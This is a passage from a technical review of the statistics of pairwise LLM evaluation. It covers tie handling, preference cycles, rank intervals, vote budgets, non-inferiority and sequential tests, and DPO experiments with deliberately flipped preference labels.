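Public data often lack the information needed to do this. *Why Global LLM Leaderboards Are Misleading* (2026) notes that the Arena dataset doesn't identify voters, although one person may have voted several times. *What Wins a Vote?* has the same problem with its bootstrap and adds that resampling by week can't replace resampling by user. The effect on the intervals may be modest. Chatbot Arena had about 2.7 votes per user in January 2024. At ρ = 0.1, that would widen intervals by about 8% if everyone voted equally often, and by more if a few users were very active.

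### Ties

The basic formula has no room for ties. Suppose 1,000 votes give the new model 460 wins, 340 losses and 200 ties. There are several ways to score them:

| Treatment of ties | New model's lead |
|---|---|
| Half a win for each model | 42 Elo points |
| Rao–Kupper model | 44 Elo points |
| Drop the ties | 53 Elo points |
| Davidson model | 53 Elo points |

*A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes both the Rao–Kupper and Davidson models. In the Rao–Kupper model, a judge can't tell two LLMs apart when the difference between them is below a threshold. The Davidson model adds a separate parameter for how common ties are. With only two LLMs, the Davidson estimate of the lead depends only on the 460 wins and 340 losses, so it matches the estimate from dropping the ties.

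This model would therefore pass or fail a release rule requiring a 50-point lead depending on how the developer handles ties. The evidence that the new model is ahead hardly changes, since dropping ties raises both the lead and its standard error. Counting ties as half-wins requires a sandwich interval, because the likelihood formula treats the 1,000 votes as clear wins and losses, which makes its interval about 12% too wide here.

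Both statistical models also assume that ties become more common as two language models' scores get closer. *Drawing Conclusions from Draws* (2025) questions how much a tie shows about the language models. In 3,000 Arena votes, draws were more likely on the queries that GPT-4.1 rated easiest and least subjective, with risk ratios of 1.37 and 1.35. Two language models may tie on a simple factual question because both know the answer, even if one is much better at harder tasks.

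### Preferences that run in a circle

A single score per model also cannot represent cycles. Suppose A beats B in 60% of votes, B beats C in 60%, and C beats A in 60%. With equal numbers of votes on each match-up, the best fit gives all three models the same score and predicts 50% everywhere. With 4,000 votes on A against B and 1,000 on each of the others, the fit puts A about 23 Elo points above C, and C about 23 above B. Changing only the number of votes per match-up has put A above C, even though C still wins 60% of their direct comparisons.

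Chiang and colleagues avoid this dependence by weighting each vote by one over the probability that the site would show that pair of models. In the example, the weighted fit gives all three models the same score. The sandwich estimator can give a valid interval for these weighted scores, but neither the scores nor the interval shows the 60–40 split. A developer deciding whether C should replace A should use the direct votes between them.

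How often this matters is uncertain, but a ranking of 45 models has 990 possible match-ups, and the formula could fit many of them poorly because it has only 44 free numbers. *Prompt Perturbation for Reliable LLM Evaluation over Comparison Graphs* (2026) warns that forcing incompatible preferences into one order can make rankings unstable or distorted. Qian, Sun and colleagues (2026) found in *Who can we trust?* that AI judges are also prone to cycles. The developer should therefore compare the fitted win rates with the observed ones before relying on the scores.

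### Intervals for ranks

A model's rank depends on its own score and every other model's, so uncertainty about the rank involves many comparisons. *Prompt-Dependent Ranking of Large Language Models with Uncertainty Quantification* (2026) treats the order of two models as resolved if the confidence interval for the difference in their scores excludes zero. A model's best possible rank is then one plus the number of models resolved as better. Its worst possible rank is the total number of models minus the number resolved as worse.

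With ordinary 95% intervals, some of these orderings will be wrong by chance. The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% error allowance by the number of comparisons. If the standard error of a difference is 5 Elo points, the lead needed to resolve an order grows as follows:

| Question about 45 models | Comparisons | Lead in standard errors | Lead in Elo points |
|---|---|---|---|
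| Is this model better than that one? | 1 | 1.96 | 10 |
| What is this model's rank? | 44 | 3.25 | 16 |
| What are all the models' ranks? | 990 | 4.05 | 20 |

In *Rank Intervals for Leaderboards*, Neuhof and Benjamini (2026) computed rank intervals for the 45 models with more than 2,000 votes each in the Arena Human Preference 140K dataset. They corrected for 44 comparisons with Holm's method, which starts as strict as Bonferroni but relaxes the requirement after each comparison it resolves. Gemini 2.5 Pro was the only model whose interval contained a single rank, first place. OpenAI's o3 had the second-highest score and an interval from 2nd to 7th. Kimi K2, 11th by score, had an interval from 9th to 20th.

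Neuhof and Benjamini compared these intervals with the "rank spread" that Arena publishes, which is based on the models' individual confidence intervals. They report that about half were identical and the others wider, though their table shows 23 identical, 21 wider and one narrower. The similarity is partly luck. Checking whether two bars overlap is a stricter test than it seems, because equally long, independent bars separate only when the gap is 2.77 standard errors of the difference, which is closer to the corrected requirement than to 1.96.

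The two approaches can disagree when two models' bars barely overlap or barely miss each other. Claude Sonnet 4's bar ended just above o3-mini's, so its rank interval stopped at 32nd, but the corrected test of the difference found no significant difference between them and extended the interval to 35th. Last-placed Magistral Medium's bar overlapped Mistral Small 3.1's by less than three points, but the test did find a significant difference, which narrowed Magistral Medium's rank interval from 43rd–45th to 44th–45th.

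Neuhof and Benjamini's 95% guarantee applies to each model separately, so about two of 45 intervals could be wrong. That guarantee is enough for a developer who asks about one model chosen in advance. Someone who picks a model after seeing the ranking needs intervals that have a 95% probability of all being correct. *Quantifying Ranking Uncertainty in LLM Benchmarks* (2026) explains that these intervals are wider but remain valid whichever models the reader selects.

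Bonferroni can require a larger lead than necessary here because errors in differences that involve the same model or the same votes tend to be correlated. *Low Rank for Rank* (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) accounts for this with a multiplier bootstrap, which repeatedly gives each vote's contribution to the estimates a random weight and records the largest standardised error among all the differences. The 95th percentile of these largest errors becomes the required lead. The paper then sorts models into those clearly in the top group, those clearly outside it and those that could be either.

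A plain bootstrap of the ranks is riskier. In Neuhof and Benjamini's simulations, its nominal 95% intervals contained the true ranks 98% of the time when all models differed, but only 66% of the time when some were exactly equal. If ten models are equally good, a correct interval for each has to run from 1st to 10th. But one of them will come top by luck, and most resamples of the same data will also rank it high, so its bootstrap interval tends to be too narrow.

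### Random flips shrink the scores

Every interval so far describes the win rate in the recorded labels, which random flips pull towards 50%. For a true win rate p, the recorded one is

$$p' = \varepsilon + (1 - 2\varepsilon)p$$

At ε = 0.20, the 42-point lead shrinks to 25 points. After 100,000 votes, the interval runs from about 23 to 27. Collecting more votes narrows the interval around 25 without moving it closer to 42.

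Large leads shrink by a greater proportion than small ones. A true win rate of 90% is a lead of 382 points, but at ε = 0.20 it appears as 74%, or 182 points. Even a model that truly wins every comparison would appear to win only 80% of them, which caps the measured lead at 241 points. Because leads shrink by different proportions, flips also make the Bradley–Terry formula fit the data less well. If A truly beats B on 75% of pairs, and B beats C equally often, the formula gives A a 90% win rate against C. After flips, A's lead over B and B's lead over C each appear as 107.5 points, for a total of 215, while direct votes between A and C give a lead of 182.

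A developer who knows ε can reverse the shrinkage with p = (p′ − ε)/(1 − 2ε). If the new model wins 536 of 1,000 votes and ε is 0.20, the correction moves the estimate from 53.6% to 56% and widens the interval by a factor of 1/(1 − 2ε), from 50.5%–56.7% to 50.8%–61.2%. But agreement data rarely determine ε precisely, and if the true value were 0.10, the corrected estimate would be 54.5%. Close calls should not be counted in ε, because correcting for them would exaggerate the lead. The correction is unnecessary for deciding only which of two models is ahead, because a flip rate below one half never changes which model is expected to win more votes.

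With more models, flips can change the order if some comparisons are noisier than others. Suppose C and D would each beat a reference model on 70% of pairs, but careful annotators with ε = 0.05 judge C and careless ones with ε = 0.25 judge D. C then appears to lead the reference by 131 points and D by 70, although the two models are equally good. Shuffling the assignments so that every annotator judges every model prevents this.

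Qian and colleagues adjust for differences between AI judges by dividing the gap between two models' scores by a number specific to each judge, with larger numbers for noisier judges. The fit estimates these numbers together with the scores, without human labels. It requires several judges, because a noisy judge comparing very different models can produce similar votes to a less noisy judge comparing similar ones. A bias that all the judges share would remain in the scores.

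### Shared bias stays outside every interval

In the earlier example, annotators' preference for long answers gave one of two equally good models an expected win rate of 55%, a lead of about 35 Elo points. The sandwich estimator doesn't correct this bias, because it measures scatter around the biased average. Neither does resampling votes, prompts or annotators, because every resample includes annotators with the same preference.

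The developer can estimate part of the bias by adding features of the responses to the model. *What Wins a Vote?* does this with differences in presentation, such as formatting, length and variety of vocabulary. With length alone, the log-odds that A wins become

$$\text{score}(A) - \text{score}(B) + \gamma \times (\text{length of A's answer} - \text{length of B's answer})$$

Here γ measures how strongly voters favour longer answers, and the scores estimate how the models would compare at equal length. The adjustment corrects only for features the developer has measured. It can also remove real differences in quality, since some answers are longer because they are more complete. The votes alone aren't enough to tell whether γ comes from a preference for length itself or for completeness.

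## How many labels a decision needs

A developer computes a confidence interval from votes already collected. The developer can use a similar calculation before buying any votes to find how many the decision will need.

### From a margin to a number of votes

Suppose the new model's true win rate is 50% plus δ, and the developer wants to show that it differs from 50%. With n independent votes, the observed win rate has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). A two-sided test with a 5% false-positive rate finds a difference when the observed rate is more than z₁ = 1.96 standard errors from 50%. If the true rate were exactly on that cut-off, the observed one would fall short of it half of the time, so power would be only 50%. For 90% power, the true rate has to lie another z₂ = 1.28 standard errors beyond the cut-off:

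$$\delta = \frac{z_1+z_2}{2\sqrt{n}}, \qquad n \approx \frac{(z_1+z_2)^2}{4\delta^2} = \frac{2.63}{\delta^2}$$

| True win rate | Votes for 80% power | Votes for 90% power | Votes for 90% power at ε = 0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 52% | 4,906 | 6,567 | 18,242 |
| 55% | 785 | 1,051 | 2,919 |
| 60% | 196 | 263 | 730 |
| 70% | 49 | 66 | 182 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of votes needed. The formula slightly overstates this number for large margins, because the standard error shrinks as the win rate moves away from 50%. For example, *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of whether AI judges favour their own answers to medical questions, planned for 114 observations to detect a 65% win rate with 90% power, while the formula gives 117.

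A developer with a fixed budget can use the same formula to find the smallest margin that n votes can detect with 90% power, which is 1.62/√n. The smallest detectable win rate is therefore 66% with 100 votes, 57% with 500 and 55% with 1,000. If a test with 500 votes finds no significant difference, the new model could still easily have a true win rate of 55%.

No such formula exists for ranking many systems at once, but researchers can simulate the study instead. *A Dual Evaluation for Music Transcription* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) did this for a listening test of 24 systems that turn piano recordings into sheet music, counting a simulated study as a success if its ranking was stable. The simulated studies succeeded 87% of the time with 1,800 judgments and 92% of the time with 2,400. The real study collected 3,180 judgments from 106 people, or about 12 for each of the 276 pairs of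 systems. That may be enough to put 24 systems in rough order, but 12 judgments alone can't show which of two closely matched systems is better.

### How flips raise the number

Random flips shrink a true margin δ to a recorded margin of (1 − 2ε)δ. Putting the smaller margin into the formula gives

$$n_{\text{noisy}} = \frac{2.63}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2\,\delta^2} = \frac{n}{(1-2\varepsilon)^2}$$

At ε = 0.20 the developer needs 2.8 times as many votes. If all annotators have the same flip rate and make errors independently, κ equals (1 − 2ε)², so the multiplier is simply 1/κ. With κ = 0.46, for example, detecting a 55% win rate takes about 2,300 votes instead of 1,051. (This is the cost of noise in a comparison. How much extra data training needs is a question for experiments.)

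The multiplier applies only to a margin stated for error-free labels. Suppose earlier votes with ε = 0.20 gave a win rate of 53.6%. Flips have already shrunk the margin from 0.06 to 0.036, so the formula gives 2.63/0.036² ≈ 2,030 votes without the multiplier. Applying the multiplier to the error-free margin of 0.06 gives the same answer. Applying it to 0.036 would count the noise twice and raise the requirement to about 5,600 votes.

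The multiplier 1/κ is also too large when close calls are what lowers kappa, because they don't count towards ε.

### Margins in real comparisons

In *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?*, Lee (2026) applied the formula to votes from Chatbot Arena and MT-Bench. After discarding ties, Lee kept the 34 Arena model pairs with at least 200 remaining votes, along with 15 pairs from MT-Bench.

| Position among the pairs | Arena margin (95% interval) | Votes for 90% power | MT-Bench margin (95% interval) | Votes for 90% power |
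|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.082 (0.057–0.186) | 395 | 0.047 (0.007–0.230) | 1,175 |
| 25th percentile | 0.190 (0.088–0.264) | 73 | 0.187 (0.037–0.285) | 75 |
| Median | 0.321 (0.216–0.371) | 26 | 0.285 (0.181–0.403) | 32 |

Most of these comparisons were easy. The median Arena pair had a win rate of 82%, which 26 votes would usually detect. Close pairs need far more votes. Six of the 34 Arena pairs (17.6%) had margins of at most 0.10, and their median margin of 0.072 implies 506 votes. Three of the 15 MT-Bench pairs were this close, and their median margin of 0.037 implies 1,878 votes. Lee writes in the introduction that margins up to 0.10 imply at least 500 votes, but 263 are enough at 0.10. About 500 votes are needed at the median margin of the close Arena pairs.

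Six pairs are very few to generalise from. If the 34 pairs were a random sample, the true share of close comparisons could be between about 7% and 35%, and the real uncertainty is larger because the same models appear in several pairs. For the 10th percentile on MT-Bench, the interval for the margin implies a need for between 50 and 54,000 votes. Pairs of models with many Arena votes may also differ from the pairs a developer cares about. A model and its direct successor can be close or far apart. OpenAI reported a 56% preference for o3-mini, which would take about 730 votes to detect, while Anthropic reported 70% for Sonnet 4.6, which would take 66.

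Lee also found close comparisons in other data. The observed margin was at most 0.10 for 14% of comparisons between AI-generated images and for 41% of 66 pairs of code-writing models. These figures are less reliable than the Arena one because they include comparisons with as few as 10 votes. With 10 votes, even a model with a true win rate of 70% will have an observed margin of 0.10 or less about a third of the time.

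The budgets count only votes with a winner. Ties made up 11% of votes for the typical Arena pair and 21% for the close ones, so collecting 263 decisive votes on a close pair takes about 333 votes in total. Counting each tie as half a win for each side requires the same total, because it reduces the scatter of the votes as well as the margin. Lee concluded that the smaller margin raises the required number further, but this overstates the number needed.

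Lee's explanation for the differences between the two datasets is also doubtful. Lee argues that MT-Bench's curated questions make differences between models easier to detect because preferences vary less from prompt to prompt, and reports that for the same pair of models, the variance between prompts was about 1.5 times as high on Arena. But over 99.9% of Arena prompts had only one vote for a given pair of models. The win rate on such a prompt is either 0% or 100%, so the variance across these prompts includes all the randomness of a single vote. MT-Bench has several votes per question, which Lee used to separate out some of that randomness, so the ratio compares two different quantities.

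The MT-Bench margins were also no larger at any of the three positions in the table. When Lee drew samples of 50 votes per pair, typical differences were clearer on MT-Bench, but the Arena samples seem to have come from many more pairs than the 34. Curated prompts may still help, since a developer can leave out questions that any model answers well. But the resulting win rate describes the chosen questions and may be larger than the one users would produce.

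### Why a small pilot misleads

Lee recommends starting with a pilot of 30 to 100 decisive votes and putting its margin into the formula. In the paper's example, a pilot of 50 votes gives a win rate of 56%, and the formula then requires 731 votes for the full test. But the 95% interval for the win rate runs from 42% to 70%. If the true rate were 70%, 67 votes would be enough, but no number would be enough at 50%, and below 50% the new model is the worse one.

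If the true win rate is 56%, about one pilot in four will show 62% or more. A developer who relied on such a pilot would buy at most 182 votes for the main test, giving it less than 40% power.

Lee reports a correlation of 0.93 between margins from the first 50 votes and final margins. The pairs covered a wide range of margins, so this doesn't show that 50 votes are enough for close comparisons. Fifty votes can easily distinguish a 55% win rate from a 90% one and still fail to distinguish 52% from 58%.

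Setting δ to the smallest improvement that would justify a release is safer than basing it on a pilot. If the developer would release for a 55% win rate but not for 52%, the test needs about 1,050 votes regardless of the pilot's result. A pilot is still useful for finding unclear instructions and estimating how many votes will be ties.

### Moving votes to the most informative prompts

A vote's value for detecting a difference grows with the square of the margin, so one vote on a type of prompt with a margin of 0.20 is worth about four on a type with a margin of 0.10. A developer who knew where the models differed most could use fewer votes by concentrating on those prompts. Lee examined whether this works when the developer doesn't know this in advance.

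Lee proves that, in the worst case, no way of allocating votes across types of prompt does better than allocating them in proportion to normal use by more than a constant factor. If the developer gives some types fewer votes than their share of normal use, the models' whole difference might lie in the type with the greatest shortfall, where the test is least likely to find it. Proportional allocation avoids this problem because no type gets less than its share.

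Lee also tested a two-stage method in which the developer collects a few votes on every type, then collects the rest on the 10–30% of types with the largest observed margins. In simulations, this raised power when a few types accounted for most of the difference between the models and lowered it when the difference was spread evenly. By Lee's rule, the first stage would need at least 23 votes on each of ten types, or 230 in total, and would still leave a standard error of about 10 percentage points on each type's win rate.

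Lee then replayed the method on real votes. On Arena, with prompts grouped by features such as language, it did not raise average power and sometimes reduced power. On MT-Bench, with each question treated as a type, it raised average power from 6.7% to 8.1%, with most of the gain in a few pairs. Both figures are very low, since a test with a 5% false-positive rate finds a difference between identical models 5% of the time.

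Concentrating the votes can also mislead a release decision. Suppose the new model wins 60% of comparisons on coding, which makes up a fifth of use, and 47.5% on everything else, so its overall win rate is 50%. A test with most of its votes on coding would probably show a clear advantage, even though users as a whole would be no better off. To estimate the overall win rate, the developer has to keep some votes on every type of task and weight the results by each type's share of normal use.

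### More prompts or more votes per prompt

Several votes on one prompt tend to go the same way, because one model may simply have given the better answer there. If each prompt gets m votes and two votes on the same prompt have correlation ρ, the required number of votes grows by the design effect

$$1 + (m-1)\rho$$

The correlation depends on how much the win rate varies between prompts. If its standard deviation is about 22 percentage points, ρ is roughly 0.22²/0.25 ≈ 0.2. Detecting a 55% win rate with 90% power then takes:

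| Votes per prompt | Design effect | Total votes | Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 1,051 | 1,051 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1,261 | 631 |
| 5 | 1.8 | 1,892 | 378 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2,943 | 294 |
| 20 | 4.8 | 5,045 | 252 |

Collecting one vote per prompt always requires the fewest votes in total. Collecting more votes per prompt reduces the number of prompts needed, but never below 1,051 × 0.2 ≈ 210. A developer with only 200 prompts therefore can't reach 90% power for this margin, no matter how many votes they collect.

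Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains the same limit for tests in which a model answers each question several times. More answers per question average out the luck in each answer, but not the luck in which questions the test includes. In an example where the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, two answers per question cut the variance by a third, four cut it by half, and even unlimited answers would cut it by only two thirds. Miller also measured the effect of clustering. On DROP, a reading test with about 16 questions per passage, the correct standard error was three times the one that assumes independence. On RACE-H, with about three questions per passage, it was only 10% larger. These results come from test scores, so they don't give a ρ for preference votes, but they show why a developer should estimate ρ from earlier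 data instead of assuming it's small.

The cheapest design depends on the cost of a prompt. If a new prompt costs c times as much as a vote, the best number of votes per prompt is about

$$m = \sqrt{c\,\frac{1-\rho}{\rho}}$$

Prompts that users send anyway cost almost nothing, so one vote on each is best. A prompt that an expert has to write might cost as much as four votes. If ρ = 0.2, it is then best to collect four votes on each of about 420 prompts, which costs 36% less than collecting one vote on each of 1,051.

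Evidence from other labelling tasks mostly favours spreading votes across more items. *Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) used some annotators' labels on emotional speech and dialogue to predict the labels of others. The first additional label on an item improved the predictions about two to three times as much as the second. Spreading a fixed budget across items beat concentrating it on fewer items in all 15 simulated settings, significantly in 14. The paper warns against treating this as a universal rule.

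Adding prompts can't make up for having too few annotators. If votes from the same annotator have a correlation of 0.1 with each other, as in the earlier example, detecting a 55% win rate takes 153 annotators at 20 votes each, and at least 106 however many votes each casts. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that accounting for each rater's habits across items raised both the total budget and the best number of raters per item. On DICES, a dataset of safety ratings for chatbot conversations, the best number rose from 40 to 100 on one measure of error. On a dataset of toxicity ratings, it rose from 9 to 20.

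Almost every Arena vote in Lee's analysis was on its own prompt, so clustering by prompt could hardly have changed the standard errors. Lee found no change and concluded that correlated votes were not a problem, but the analysis didn't group votes by voter, so it couldn't detect correlation among votes from the same person.

Lee also calculated what would happen if all the votes were slightly correlated. At a correlation of 0.001, even unlimited votes would give less precision than 1,000 independent ones, so the test could never reach the precision that a 55% win rate requires. A small shared error is enough to cause this correlation, such as instruction wording that shifts everyone's win rate by an unknown amount, typically 1.6 points.

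An AI judge can replace some of the human votes. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) uses an AI judge to predict preferences on many extra prompts, then uses the human votes to correct the judge's bias. For two models of similar quality, an AI judge that matches 80% of individual human votes correlates with them at about 0.6. With plenty of extra prompts, the developer then needs 1 − 0.6² = 64% as many human votes, or about 670 instead of 1,051. At 70% agreement, the developer needs only 16% fewer human votes.

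### Showing that a new model is no worse

If a new model is cheaper or faster, the developer may only need its answers to be good enough, not better than the old model's. Finding no significant difference doesn't show that they are good enough, because a small enough test will rarely find one even if the new answers are worse.

A non-inferiority test reverses the burden of proof. As *Suitability Filter* (2025) explains, its starting assumption is that the new model is worse by more than a tolerance fixed in advance, and the data have to rule that out. With a tolerance of 2 percentage points, the developer releases the model only if the lower end of the confidence interval is above 48%. The sample size comes from the same formula, with the tolerance in place of δ. For a one-sided 5% error rate z₁ is 1.645, so if the two models are really equal, 90% power takes

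$$n \approx \frac{(1.645+1.28)^2}{4 \times 0.02^2} \approx 5{,}400$$

votes. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026), which also uses a 2-point tolerance but to compare accuracy, sets the error rate at 2.5%. For votes that would raise the number to about 6,600. If the new model is slightly better, the test gets easier: at a true win rate of 51%, about 2,400 votes are enough at the 5% level.

*Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) compares this test with a weaker rule that blocks a release only when the data show harm. In its example, the new model is worse by 0.20, the tolerance is 0.05 and the standard error is 0.10. The weaker rule releases the model 56% of the time, while the non-inferiority test releases it less than 0.1% of the time. The weaker rule is also more likely to release a harmful model when there are fewer votes, because harm is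 then harder to show.

Random flips are more dangerous here than in a test for an improvement. At ε = 0.20, a true win rate of 48% appears as 48.8%. If the developer compares the recorded votes with 48%, a model exactly at the tolerance will pass the 5,400-vote test about 32% of the time instead of 5%. If every annotator guessed at random, any model would pass 90% of the time. To keep a 2-point tolerance for error-free labels, the developer has to raise the threshold to 48.8%, which increases the number of votes needed to about 15,000. The developer also has to know the flip rate, or at least not underestimate it.

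Small losses can add up over several releases. If each model wins only 48% of comparisons with its predecessor, the Bradley–Terry formula gives the fifth successor a win rate of about 40% against the original. Comparing each new model with a fixed older one, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the decline.

### Looking at the results early

All of these sample sizes apply only if the developer checks the result once, after collecting every vote. Checking as votes arrive and stopping as soon as the difference is significant makes two equal models more likely to appear different, because each check is another chance for a false positive. With ten equally spaced checks, each at the usual 5% level, the false-positive rate is about 19%, and a false positive is eventually certain if the checks continue without limit.

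One solution is to plan a few checks and make each one stricter. In *Searching for a higher power in the human evaluation of MT*, Wei, Kocmi and Federmann (2022) use three checks and stop only if the p-value is below 0.0221. The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the systems were equal. This stricter threshold, called a Pocock correction, keeps the overall false-positive rate at 5%. To detect a 55% win rate, the developer would plan for up to about 1,210 votes in three equal batches, compared with 1,051 for a single check. The test would use about 760 votes on average if the true win rate is 55%, and almost 1,200 if the models are equal.

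Wei and colleagues simulated this method on 4,004 comparisons between translation systems at Microsoft, each with about 1,200 ratings on a scale from 0 to 100. It achieved the same average power as a single check with about 990 ratings, a saving of 18%. They also tried stopping for futility, which means ending comparisons that are unlikely to reach significance, in this case those with a p-value above 0.5. Stopping for futility doesn't show that two systems are equal. At three times the original budget, early stopping improved efficiency by about 27%. The savings came from comparisons with large differences, which reached significance early, and from those with tiny differences, which were stopped for futility.

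An early stop also tends to exaggerate the winner's lead. In the three-batch plan, a new model with a true win rate of 55% can win at the first check only if its observed win rate is at least 55.7%. The prompts have to arrive in random order too, because a batch that contains all the coding questions may not represent the rest.

Anytime-valid methods allow a check after every vote. One way to understand them is as a bet against the claim that the models are equal. The developer starts with $1 of imaginary money and bets on each vote at fair odds. If the models really are equal, no betting strategy can expect to make a profit, and the chance of ever reaching $20 is at most 1 in 20. The developer can therefore stop whenever the total reaches $20 and keep the false-positive rate at or below 5%. A simple strategy that spreads its bets evenly over all possible win rates has, after w wins in n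 votes,

$$E_n = \frac{2^n\, w!\,(n-w)!}{(n+1)!}$$

dollars. With 560 wins in 1,000 votes this comes to about $54, which is enough to stop. The price of the flexibility is a stricter threshold: after 1,000 votes this strategy needs 556 wins, compared with 531 for a single planned check. The win rates that the same kind of bet has not yet ruled out form an always-valid confidence interval, which the developer can read at any time.

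Leaderboards have the same problem because people check them constantly. *Anytime-Valid LLM Leaderboards via Benchmark-weighted and Block-Factorized e-Processes* (2026) notes that most methods for ranking models assume a fixed amount of data and don't protect against repeated checks. That protection requires stricter thresholds, which leave more comparisons undecided. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026), an anytime-valid test left five of nine neighbouring pairs unresolved on a difficult question-answering benchmark, while a test at a fixed sample size left four.

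Some researchers prefer Bayesian methods, which combine the data with prior beliefs. *Knowing When to Stop* (2026) argues that Bayesian conclusions remain valid whatever rule ended data collection. This is true of them as statements of belief given the prior, but they don't guarantee a false-positive rate. A developer who starts by treating all win rates as equally likely, and stops once the new model has a 97.5% probability of being better, will approve a model that is only as good as the old one about as often as someone who keeps checking for significance.

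That paper's software instead stops when the estimate is precise enough. This avoids most of the problem, because the decision to stop doesn't depend on which model is ahead. But it saves few votes on close comparisons. When the win rate is near 50%, an interval of plus or minus 3 points takes about 1,070 votes whichever model is ahead, so the developer could just as well have fixed the number in advance.

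## Experiments that add wrong labels to training data

A developer comparing two finished models can calculate how many extra votes a given flip rate requires. The effect of flipped labels on training is harder to calculate, so researchers measure it by adding errors on purpose. They take preference pairs with labels they treat as correct, flip a known share of the labels, train a model on the result, and repeat this at several flip rates. Only the labels differ between runs, so any drop in quality beyond chance variation comes from the flips.

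### An early experiment with known labels

The design needs labels that are correct to begin with, and human annotators can't guarantee those. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, instead treated the scores of a reward model as the truth. They trained this 11-billion-parameter model on human preferences. They then generated eight responses to each prompt with a 770-million-parameter language model, grouped them into four pairs, and labelled each pair according to the reward model's scores. After flipping some labels, they trained the language model on the pairs with DPO. They also used the reward model to compare the trained model's responses with those of the same model before DPO. If training had no effect, the trained model's win rate would be about 50%.

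The experiment covered two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying in dialogues from Anthropic's helpfulness data. It tested three kinds of noise. Random noise flips every pair with the same probability. Stochastic noise draws each label from the Bradley–Terry formula, so it mostly affects pairs with similar scores. Gaussian noise adds a random error to each response's score before the comparison, as an inaccurate reward model might. The flip rates ranged from 5% to 50%, and each experiment was repeated 5 to 10 times.

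Below a flip rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points, but above 40% it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. At 45%, the trained model still beat the model from before this training more than half of the time, but at 50% it did worse than before training. The three kinds of noise did similar harm at the same flip rate. Increasing β, which holds the model closer to its reference copy, didn't reduce the damage, and neither did randomly switching off more of the network during training.

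The steepening makes sense because correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 100(1 − 2ε) in every 100 labels. Raising ε by ten percentage points always reduces this margin by 20, which is a fifth of the margin when ε starts at zero but all of it when ε starts at 40%.

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, work out what flips do to a model that fits the labels perfectly. If careful people would always choose the better response, such a model separates the two responses' scores by

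$$r(\text{better}) - r(\text{worse}) = \ln\frac{1-\varepsilon}{\varepsilon}$$

The gap is 2.2 at ε = 0.10, 1.4 at 0.20 and 0.4 at 0.40. The better response still ranks higher, but in DPO a smaller gap means the model moves less from its reference copy. At ε = 0.50 a perfectly fitted model wouldn't move at all, but a real one still fits chance patterns in the labels, which may be why Gao and colleagues' model got worse.

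The position of real datasets on this curve is less certain. Gao and colleagues put the noise in preference data at 20–40%, and cite 19–37% for human labels on MT-Bench. The 19% and 37% match the rates at which people disagreed with each other, excluding and including ties, so they aren't flip rates. If errors are independent, 19% disagreement corresponds to a flip rate of ε ≈ 0.11, where the curve slopes gently.

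### Later experiments and their smaller losses

In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) found that plain DPO lost much less. They trained Meta's Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct separately on 20,000 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data and on 20,000 pairs from UltraFeedback. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judged whether the trained model's responses were more helpful than a reference response.

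| Flips added | Net push left | Win rate, Anthropic data | Win rate, UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | 84.5% | 60.3% |
| 20% | 60% | 81.8% | 58.3% |
| 30% | 40% | 81.5% | 57.0% |
| 40% | 20% | 79.6% | 55.5% |

Flipping 40% of the labels lowered the win rate by just under five points on both datasets. Part of the contrast with the earlier study probably comes from the different baselines. Gao and colleagues compared each model with itself before DPO, so their win rate measures only what DPO added. A win rate against a reference response also reflects what the model could do before DPO. If the model already beat the reference 78% of the time before DPO, training on the unflipped Anthropic labels added 6.5 points, and the flips removed three quarters of that gain. If it started at 60%, the flips removed only a fifth of the gain.

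The studies also used different judges. In the earlier one, the same reward model supplied the labels and judged the results, so the evaluation captured everything the labels taught. GPT-4o-mini's preferences can differ from the annotators', and where they do, the measured results don't improve when a model learns the labels or worsen when flipped labels disrupt that learning.

The later study's baseline was also less clean. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, cite an estimate that 25–30% of Anthropic's labels are noise before anyone adds flips. UltraFeedback has a similar problem. In *PLC-DPO* (2026), an independent reward model disagreed with 22.9% of 8,000 supposedly clean labels, although some of those disagreements may be the reward model's own mistakes. If a quarter of the original labels are wrong, flipping 40% at random gives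 a total of

$$0.25 \times 0.60 + 0.75 \times 0.40 = 45\%$$

The experiment would then have compared 25% with 45% rather than 0% with 40%. This difference alone doesn't explain the small loss, because Gao and colleagues' curve falls steeply towards the end of that range.

The number of passes through the data may matter as well. Nishimori and colleagues trained their language models on each pair once during DPO. In a separate experiment, they trained a small image network for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, where the larger digit counted as the better "response". With the standard loss, its accuracy dropped from 89.8% without flips to 73.9% with 20% of labels flipped and 58.3% with 40% flipped. Repeating a wrong label 100 times gives a network more opportunity to memorise it, but this network was also far smaller than the language models and was not pretrained.

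Experiments from 2026 on larger models don't give a single figure for the harm from flipped labels. Ji and Wan (2026), in *TLRS-DPO*, mainly used 7- and 8-billion-parameter models and scored them on AlpacaEval 2.0, where an AI judge also compares responses with fixed reference responses. Plain DPO had a win rate of 62.8% with the original labels and lost 8.7% with 20% flips. If that means percentage points, the loss is more than three times what Nishimori and colleagues measured at the same flip rate. The scoring method therefore can't explain all the variation between studies. Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu (2026), in *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, report a steady decline for plain DPO between 10% and 30% flips. *CompassDPO* (2026), which uses safety preferences and flip rates up to 30%, describes plain DPO as highly sensitive to flipped labels.

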